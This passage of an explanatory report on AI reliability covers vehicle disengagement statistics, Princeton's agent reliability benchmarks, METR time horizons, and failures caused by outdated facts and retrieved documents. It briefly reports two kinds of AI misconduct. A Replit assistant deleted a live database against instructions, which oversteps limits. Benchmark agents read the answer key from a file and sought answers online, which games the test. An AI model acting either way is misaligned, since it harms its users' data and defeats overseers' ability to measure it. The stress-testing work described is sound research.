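where t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate, and β is its trend. A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
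| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but its rate was seven times as high. If each company's rate stayed constant, a Waymo car would have a 92% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a disengagement, compared with 55% for a Zoox car. This difference doesn't show that Waymo's technology was better. Hong and colleagues note that Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where the streets may cause more disengagements regardless of the software.

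Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, or about 40% over two years. An ordinary Poisson model gives an estimated β of −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011. The estimate is 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. But a Poisson model assumes that the variance of each monthly count equals its expected value, and the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice as large. To allow for this extra variation, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The estimate is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, so the trend can't be distinguished from no change.

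The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain significant after the same correction. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor instead of claiming progress. Waymo may still have improved, since the interval includes a fall of 5% a month.

The correction allows for the extra variation but does not identify its cause, which could be changes in the fleet or in the routes. Pan and colleagues' monthly totals also hide differences between vehicles. Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failure because they depend partly on the test driver's judgment and leave out dangerous driving that nobody interrupts. If test drivers came to trust the cars more, the disengagement rate would fall even if the cars drove no better.

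### Incidents without exposure

Reports of language-model failures rarely include how often the model was used. One of Pan and colleagues' examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal case about an airline chatbot that gave inaccurate information on bereavement fares. The case shows that such failures happen but not how often, because a complaint doesn't show how many questions the chatbot answered or how many other customers received wrong answers and never complained.

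Trends in incident counts are just as hard to interpret. If reported incidents double in a year when use triples, the number of reports per use has fallen by a third. Reports may also rise because more people have learned where to send them.

*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* calls for transparent incident reporting so that regulators can calculate measures such as mean time to failure. The ISO/IEC proposal for TS 25570 would estimate reliability from a system's failure logs. Both approaches also require a record of how much the system was used. The company that runs a service usually has this information. Anthropic, for example, could report the share of requests affected by its routing error because it knew the total number of requests.

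Pan and colleagues say that no field repository yet combines records of AI failures with exposure and operating conditions. They recommend that agent operators record task-hours or tool calls, along with each failure, its severity, and the versions of the model and tools involved. Until such records exist, they consider incident collections useful for studying causes but not for estimating failure rates.

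### Accelerated tests

Rare failures take a long time to appear in ordinary use, so engineers try to produce them sooner. Pan and colleagues take three methods from *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021):

- Use-rate acceleration runs more tasks in the same time, such as a month's requests in an hour.
- Input-data acceleration adds errors, attacks or an unbalanced mix of inputs.
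- Environment acceleration creates difficult conditions, such as bad weather for a car or faulty tools for an agent.

If requests are independent, running them faster doesn't change the failure rate per request, so the test result applies directly to ordinary use. However, the test can miss failures that depend on how much time has passed, such as a password that expires after 30 days.

Testing on harder inputs reveals more failures, but the measured failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Engineers who test a hardware component at high temperature can often convert the result to an estimate for normal temperatures because they know how heat shortens the component's life. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software generally has no such stress factor, since it fails on particular combinations of events. They consider stress tests useful for debugging but not for measuring reliability.

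Suppose the assistant fails on 20% of questions that contain five typing errors. If 1% of customers' questions are that badly typed, they add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If only 0.01% are, they add 0.002 points. The tester needs the usage profile to know which figure applies.

An accelerated test can also favour the wrong version of a system. If version A fails on 5% of badly typed questions and 0.2% of ordinary ones, while version B fails on 10% and 0.1%, A looks better in the test. But B fails less often overall if fewer than about 2% of customers' questions are badly typed.

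Pan and colleagues also recommend accelerated tests to check whether a system detects a failure, contains it and recovers. A shop could deliberately disconnect the assistant's order database to see whether the assistant invents a delivery date or passes the customer to staff. Waiting for the database to fail by itself might take months, and any mistake the assistant made would then affect a real customer.

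## Have newer AI agents become more reliable?

Newer AI agents complete more tasks than older ones, but by one set of measures they have become only slightly more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In tau-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The Princeton group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

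They ran each task five times without changes, and also tested three kinds of perturbation:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations.
- A program interfered with the agent's calls to its tools, triggering a fault such as a time-out or a server error with probability 0.2.
- The tools used different names and formats for the same information, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

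After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

### How the scores are formed

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they derived from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the score is formed |
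|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same result, take the same actions and use similar resources | average of the three parts |
| Robustness | accuracy under faults, changed formats and rewordings | each accuracy divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1, then averaged |
| Predictability | whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
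| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times their average severity |

The predictability score is a form of the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, which uses the squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent is 80% confident, the squared gap is 0.04 when it succeeds and 0.64 when it fails.

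The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives the top agent 0.82, 0.94 and 0.84, which average 0.87.

The average excludes safety because a high average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The separate safety score can hide this too, since an agent that commits violations of the highest severity in 1% of tasks still scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An operator therefore needs to look at the worst violations as well as the score.

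### What the study found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. The first version of the study, which covered 18 months and about 500 benchmark runs according to the post *New Paper*, reached the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the group added later, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

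The combined results for both benchmarks on the dashboard show how far the 15 agents differ on each measure:

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same result in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Similar use of resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
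| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. The order matters to anyone who has to audit or undo an agent's work, even when the final result is right.

Consistency scores are easier to interpret as how often two runs of the same task give different results. Correcting for the bias from using only five runs lowers the scores of 0.55 and 0.87 to 0.44 and 0.84. At these corrected scores, two runs differ 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

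Rabanser and colleagues describe this kind of consistency as low for all models, and report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. But on the dashboard, the four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, also have the four highest scores for consistent results, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent comes next at 0.80. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, so agents with middling accuracy have the most room to vary.

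### Faults, rewordings and confidence

Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. But the program that injected the faults also retried each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries failed only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so although the program injected faults into 20% of calls, agents saw a fault on only about 2%. In a task with ten calls, the chance of seeing any fault was about 19%. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents cope when a tool is down for an hour.

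The agents' scores differed more when tasks were reworded, especially on GAIA, where Princeton University's *Benchmark* page gives scores from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored only 0.77. Its accuracy was 68.5% with the original wording, so it must have been about 53% with the rewordings.

Most of the recent leading models lost little accuracy when tau-bench tasks were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can send the agent on a different web search and lead to further mistakes. A good result on a tightly structured test therefore gives little assurance about open-ended research tasks.

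An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where its confidence is 80%. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, although agents remained overconfident on tau-bench.

Discrimination measures whether an agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it completes than to those it fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination has improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80%, scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in finding the 20% of tasks it got wrong. An operator who wanted staff to check the doubtful cases would need a better signal than the agent's own confidence.

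The safety results were more encouraging, as the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones and severe violations were rare. The most common violations on tau-bench were wrong charges and refunds. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is not a fully reliable judge.

### How much depends on the formula?

An agent can get a high reliability score while failing most of its tasks. On GAIA, agents with accuracies of 25.7% and 76.2% both scored 0.82 for reliability. The weaker agent scored this high because it failed consistently and because the robustness score compares each agent only with its own normal accuracy. A customer who needs the right refund would still find the more accurate agent far more reliable.

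The predictability score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Suppose two agents each report their average success rate as their confidence on every task. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks scores 0.75, and one that succeeds on 90% scores 0.91. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from accuracy.

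Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, or 0.76 on GAIA alone. But on the combined scores, ten more points of accuracy are associated with only about 0.026 more reliability. This fits the study's finding that reliability rose slowly, which is partly a result of how the score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most agents were already near the maximum for it, so even a large improvement in the other components raises the average only modestly.

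The comparison also looks different if one measures the distance from a perfect score. Between the lowest and the highest agent, the shortfall in accuracy falls from 83 points to 20, or by 76%. The shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by 58%. Reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest. (These are the worst and best agents, not the oldest and newest.)

Equal weighting is also a choice, and users can change the weights. An operator whose tools never change format has no reason to give the format-change test the same weight as the rewording test.

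Capping the ratio at 1 introduces a small bias. Even if a perturbation has no real effect, chance will sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it. If the ratio is 0.95 in half of such tests and 1.05 in the other half, the cap turns 1.05 into 1, and the average becomes 0.975 instead of 1. The effect can be larger on tau-bench, where one extra failure in a pass through the 26 tasks lowers accuracy by almost 4 points.

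None of these scores measures reliability in the classical sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a stated period. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measures a working substitute. They think the classical definition does not yet transfer to agents because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will meet or what conditions it will work under. Pan and colleagues are more willing to apply it now, provided that each claim specifies those things for one particular system. The two positions are compatible in practice, since a shop can specify those things for its own assistant even though a general benchmark can't do so for every user.

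### One scaffold and two settings

A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls the model's input at each step. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, so their results describe the combination of model and scaffold.

The choice of scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. Princeton University's *HAL*, an agent leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the agent benchmark CORE-Bench when a scaffold based on Claude Code replaced the original one, though corrections to the grading accounted for part of the gain. The improvement led the Princeton group to declare the benchmark solved.

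Researchers at Princeton University also found faults in the GAIA scaffold. Agents could reach the answer key through a file in their working directory and recognise the benchmark from folder names, and they sometimes went straight to websites that hosted the answers. A missing software component also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. Such faults can make an agent look more reliable than it is on measures of consistency, because it may repeatedly succeed by looking up answers or repeatedly fail because it can't open a spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version.

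The trend over time is also harder to interpret because only the reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings. One of the five models from 2024 was a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten later ones. If the default settings add random variation, the newer group was at a disadvantage on consistency and may have improved more than measured. Running all the models at the settings customers use would give a fairer comparison for practical purposes.

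Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures. In one, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. They say that testing the assistant with reworded instructions would have revealed whether it still followed the prohibition. This is plausible, but they made the claim in hindsight and did not run the tests on the products involved.

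### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be calibrated by always reporting full confidence. One could therefore argue that developers need only raise accuracy and don't need a separate reliability score.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but say that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks will keep getting harder. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. For example, two agents on the dashboard have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%. After the correction for five runs, two runs of the same task disagree 28% of the time for the first agent and 21% for the second. Yet the first is more robust to rewordings, scoring 0.96 against 0.87.

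The reply rebuts the claim that a buyer needs to know only an agent's accuracy. It is less convincing as evidence that reliability needs separate research, because the high correlation between the two means that work on accuracy might bring most of the improvement. The case for separate research is strongest for discrimination, where the most accurate agent was among the worst.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion, whereas a customer-service agent's mistake takes effect immediately. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable in customer service.

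### Evidence from other tests

As a rough comparison, a model's five runs agreed on about 80% of problems in the programming tests by Zhou and colleagues. By the Princeton formula, that is a score of 0.81 to 0.87 for consistent results, about the same as the best four agents here. Those problems did not involve long sequences of tool calls, which may be why ordinary models did as well on them as the best agents did on GAIA and tau-bench.

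Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* argues that agents don't fail at random. Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, reports that the best model reliably completed 52% of routine business tasks. It also claims that a second attempt usually produces the same wrong answer, that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way, and that newer versions still fail this way. It attributes these failures to the models' poor understanding of what a company's policy requires. Toloka has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since better data would be an obvious remedy.

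The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Princeton measure records only whether a run passed or failed. Suppose the returns assistant approves an invalid refund in two of five runs, both times because it misread the same clause. The results vary even though the mistake is the same. Repeating the task would show that something is wrong, but finding out what to fix would require reading the transcripts. If an agent made the same mistake in all five runs, the results wouldn't vary, so repeating the task wouldn't reveal a problem.

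### Longer tasks

The Princeton tests are short, with a limit of ten minutes per task on GAIA and five on tau-bench. Agents increasingly work on longer jobs, where more can go wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how success changes with task length.

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It times people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Horizons refer to human time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish or fail a four-hour task in a few minutes.

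The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of these results. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, any one of which can ruin it, and the risk is the same for each minute of human working time. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for reliability at a constant failure rate, with human working time as the exposure. For 80% success, t/h must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than one minute.

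Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit this pattern. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. At a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. A user who estimated the 80% horizon by applying Ord's ratio to the 50% horizon would have overestimated it more than threefold.

A mix of tasks can produce such a low ratio even if every kind of task has a constant failure rate. Suppose that, at every length, 70% of tasks have a 50% horizon of ten hours and the other 30% have a 50% horizon of 20 minutes. On tasks of 27 minutes, the model succeeds on 97% of the first kind and 39% of the second, or about 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it succeeds on 72% of the first kind and almost none of the second, or about 50% overall. The second kind causes most of the failures on short tasks. On long tasks, the model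 already fails almost all of the second kind, so the overall success rate falls more slowly than a single failure rate would predict.

For any such mix, the ratio can be at most 0.32. A higher ratio would mean that the failure rate rises as tasks get longer. A lower ratio is compatible with Ord's model but doesn't confirm it, because the failure rate could also fall during each task, as it would if most failures came from misunderstanding the instructions at the start. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would need to group tasks by kind, run each one many times and record where the failures occur.

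The explanation matters most for tasks longer or shorter than those where the model's success rate is known. These three descriptions all have the same 50% horizon:

| Human working time | One constant failure rate | Mix of two kinds of task | S-shaped curve through both Opus 4.5 horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 23% | 33% |

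The two models differ even more at high reliability. The 99% horizon would be about four minutes with a constant failure rate and about seven seconds with the S-shaped curve. Neither figure was measured, so a company that needs 99% success has to test its own tasks at that level.

The ratio for Opus 4.5 is uncertain. METR gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon, and said its suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. If the true value were at the bottom of that interval and the 80% horizon stayed at 27 minutes, the ratio would be 0.25, not far from Ord's 0.32. More capable models are even harder to measure with the same tasks because they succeed on most of the ones whose length is known.

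METR's tasks also differ from much ordinary work in having clear instructions and results that a program or fixed rules can usually score. An office task may depend on unwritten preferences or on colleagues who change their minds. The human completion times depend on who does the work, since someone who knows a program well can repair it much faster than a newcomer. An agent with a horizon of several hours on these tasks may therefore not have the same horizon in a particular company, and the horizon doesn't measure how much damage the failed attempts would do.

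## What happens to both measures when the facts change?

An unchanged system can become wrong overnight, because the correct answer to a question can depend on the date. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, write A(q; K) for the set of valid answers to a question q when the state of the world is K. The accuracy of a stochastic system on that question is the total probability that it gives to the answers in the set:

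accuracy(q; K) = Σ P(y | q), summed over every y in A(q; K).

If an event replaces the answers in A, accuracy changes even though the output distribution P does not. Robustness of output and agreement between runs depend only on P, so they stay the same.

### The shop changes its policy

Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 on 1 July. In this version of the example, the assistant says "30 days" in 90% of runs and "60 days" in 10%, and never says "14 days". The shop also tries a second assistant, which retrieves documents before it answers. This assistant finds both the old and the new policy, and says "14 days" in 60% of runs and "30 days" in 40%.

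| | Unchanged assistant, June | Unchanged assistant, July | Version with retrieval, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by the current answer key | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Accuracy by the June answer key | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | 0.64 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Two runs give the same number of days | 82% | 82% | 52% |

Here p is the success rate measured against the answer key current at the time. The unchanged assistant is as stable as before, but it is now always wrong, so its outcome consistency rises to a perfect score. The version with retrieval is better but scores much worse on consistency. A shop that chose by consistency, or by success against an answer key from June, would pick the unchanged assistant, which gives every customer the wrong answer.

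Consistency doesn't always rise when the facts change. If the other 10% of answers had been "14 days", accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 10% and outcome consistency would have stayed at 0.64.

### What a robustness test misses

The distances between output distributions don't take into account the date or the correct answer. If the shop repeats its test of fifty rewordings on 2 July, it gets the same result as in June, and its claim about the share of runs that answer "30 days" still holds. A limit on the fall in accuracy doesn't catch the outdated answer either, because accuracy can't fall further when the system is wrong under every wording. A test that compares new answers with stored ones is misleading, because it flags an assistant that has correctly switched to "14 days" and passes one that hasn't.

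A tester can catch outdated answers by including edits that change the date in a question. If the new period applies to purchases from 1 July, "I bought these shoes on 30 June" and "I bought these shoes on 1 July" should get different answers. The right answer to "How long do I have if I buy these today?" also differs between 30 June and 1 July, so the assistant can be right on both days only if its input includes the current date.

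In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this kind of edit on 50 real changes in official guidance. They gave four open-weight models the same old document, question and answer options twice, changing only the question's date, from one when the document was valid to one when it no longer was. They measured the gap between the share of old answers while the document was valid and the share afterwards. A model that gives the old answer, "30 days", in 95% of cases dated June and 85% of those dated July would have a gap of 10 points, while a perfect model would have a gap of 100.

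Dates alone produced only small gaps. But when the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was in prose or a table. Smaller models improved less. This is a good reason for the shop to write "valid for purchases up to 30 June" on the old policy rather than rely on its publication date.

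Retrieval also creates perturbations that the user can't see, because the documents it finds are part of the model's input. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) notes that editing the document collection can change an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the host application's code, so a system can pass its tests and get worse later.

### Why past success stops counting

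Suppose an assistant has correctly answered "30 days" to 99,000 customers in a row. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 99% chance of answering the next 1,000 correctly. If the policy changes that night, it gets the next customer's question wrong. The estimate no longer applies, because all 99,000 successes came under the old policy.

The retest rule that Pan and colleagues propose has to cover changes in the facts as well as changes in the system. When the shop cuts its return period, an assistant without retrieval still has the same model, prompt and tools, so a rule limited to system changes would not trigger a retest. Pan and colleagues also describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, though no single component seems to have failed.

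Failures of this kind are also strongly correlated. Suppose the policy changes once a year and the shop takes a week to correct its assistant. Every customer who asks about the return period during that week gets an outdated answer, which amounts to about 1.9% of the year's questions about it. About 98% of days are free of these failures. If the same share of failures were spread at random over a service with 100 such questions a day, only about 14% of days would be free of them.

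For outdated answers, calendar time matters more than the number of requests, so running a year's requests in an afternoon would reveal little about them. The shop would learn more from its own records of how often its policies change and how long it takes to correct the assistant.

### Outdated answer keys

Tests go out of date, as models do. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change, and then searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. SelfAware's answer key still listed China as the most populated country, although India has overtaken it.

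The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Test and year | Time-sensitive questions | Share of those with an outdated key | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ, 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware, 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The last column matters more for a model's overall score than the middle one, which Jiang and colleagues emphasise. An error of a few points is enough to distort a comparison. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that the key marked wrong on 23% of the time-sensitive questions, or 4.5% of the whole test, compared with 8% and 1.6% for Llama-3-8B. The outdated key therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 3 points more, even though it gave more up-to-date answers.

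The 64% figure for BoolQ is hard to believe. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so even a randomly filled answer key would be wrong only about half the time. The figure also conflicts with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the searched answer on 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If the key were outdated on 64% of those questions, at least 42% of the model's answers must have been up to date and marked wrong, but the paper reports only 17%. Grading or search errors probably explain part of this discrepancy. In a manual check, about 90% of the searched answers were accurate, so search errors may have inflated the figures for the other tests as well.

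Tests designed for changing facts have the same problem. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) manually checked the reference answers to 144 questions from three such tests. Changed facts caused 86% of the annotation errors it found. In most of these cases the answer had changed, and in the rest the page cited as evidence no longer supported the answer.

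### After the training data ends

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Users still ask recent models questions well after their cutoffs. *Re-Search* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. A stated date can be inexact. DeepSeek's documentation implies a cutoff of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an outside audit estimated July.

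Daily Oracle is a test built to show how accuracy changes around this date. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, had language models write questions from each day's news, such as whether a House committee would vote unanimously for a bill that could ban TikTok. They put about 31,500 questions from 2020 to 2024 to eight models, without access to the news. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, and on multiple-choice questions from 58.3% to 51.7%. (The paper's headline figures of 21.55% and 11.33% are relative falls; in percentage points they are 14 and 6.6.)

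The decline usually began before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, scored 81% on true-or-false questions about 2020, 74% on those about 2023 and 64% on those about 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contains less text about recent events than about older ones. For events after the cutoff, a model has to predict the answer instead of recalling it, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions often fell faster.

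Missing knowledge may not explain all of the decline. When the models were given the article a question was based on, accuracy approached 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations. The later questions may also have been harder, since the questions differed from day to day and the models that wrote them changed in late 2024. Refusals also counted as errors, which explains how Mixtral-8x7B could fall to 36% on questions with two possible answers.

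Each Daily Oracle question refers to a fixed date, so its answer never changes, and a model fails because it never learned the fact. In the returns example, the assistant fails because it learned a fact that has since been replaced. Ahmed and colleagues tested this second kind of failure with 87 reversals of medical advice. Twelve models scored at or near the maximum on a control set of reversals that were years old, but on recent ones GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may simply be harder.

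Sometimes a model has learned both the old fact and the new one but gives the old one a higher probability. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open-weight models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. Each model gave the earlier holder a higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases. Where a model could produce the newer name but gave the older one a higher probability, adding a date to the question recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. This success is partly a result of how Hossain and colleagues selected these cases, which was by checking that a dated question favoured the newer name. The cases made up only 4% to 10% of the records on which a model showed that it could produce the newer name, so adding "as of 2026" to a prompt is easy but at best a partial remedy.

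### When retrieval finds the old policy

Retrieval gives a model access to facts it never learned, but the search step can easily return the wrong version of a document. Many systems rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example close to the shop's, in which a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days" and both versions are almost equally similar to the question. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes the same problem in software manuals, where a search about version 15.14.0 of Node.js returns conflicting text from three versions about whether a function is stable. Its system records which version each passage belongs to and searches accordingly, which raised accuracy on a test of such questions from 58% to 90%.

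An outdated document can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and looked only at questions that a model answered correctly without documents. After reading one outdated document, four open-weight models gave wrong answers in 17% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the field. They followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of cases. GPT-5.5 also changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

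The highest rates are a poor guide to ordinary retrieval. In the main test with the open models, the prompt described the outdated text as the "most current" documentation and included an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge, so a model that did so was obeying instructions. A neutral prompt that gave only the document's year is a fairer test. With it, a Llama model was wrong in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%, compared with 66% and 75% when told to follow the document. These figures come from only about 50 questions per model, but they are still high for documents that nobody had tampered with.

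BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of the passages are as old as the answer key. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's agreement with current facts to its agreement with the old key. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with current facts was 2.7 points higher than its agreement with the old key. With the passage, it was 12.2 points lower. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that models drew on supplied text even when told to rely on their own knowledge.

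*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was less likely to alter a model's answer about facts that change often than about facts that never change. If this holds for current models, retrieval has less effect on answers about frequently changing facts, which is where users need it most.

### Old and new documents together

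A search usually returns several documents, and a model that sees the new policy beside the old one has a better chance than a model that sees only the old one. Hu and colleagues tested this with fixed sets of documents of roughly equal length. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini, which reasoned at length before answering:

| Documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only those that support the right answer | 70.8% |
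| The same, with outdated documents | 64.6% |
| With outdated documents and others that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With republished and invented documents as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated documents alone lowered accuracy by only 6 points, since a model can usually succeed by trusting the newest document. That rule fails when the newest document covers a different case. If in November the shop publishes a 60-day period for Christmas gifts, an assistant that trusts the newest document will tell a customer with ordinary shoes that they have 60 days. Hu and colleagues also swapped the dates of right and outdated documents without changing their content, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the source addresses of right and unreliable documents lowered it by 23.6 points, so the models relied heavily on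 these labels.

Better search tools don't remove this difficulty. Hu and colleagues traced the errors of the two strongest systems in their test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that conflicting evidence caused more of them than missing evidence did. The models had often retrieved everything they needed and still gave the wrong answer.

Ranking documents partly by date reduces the harm from outdated ones. When Ahmed and colleagues did this for sets of one current and two outdated documents, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top. A shop that re-uploads its whole website every night would get no benefit, because every page would have the same date.

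### What search repairs

Live web search helps with questions about changing facts. FreshQA, an early test of such questions, has a fixed set whose answers people re-check every week. On the 49 FreshQA questions that Hu and colleagues used, search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 69% to 86% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 43% to 80%. On all 144 questions from the three tests, GPT-5.4 reached 70%.

These questions make clear what the model should look for, but many real requests don't. Phukan and colleagues built pairs of requests around deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March. One request asks directly whether he is alive. The other asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book, and a model fails if it recommends him.

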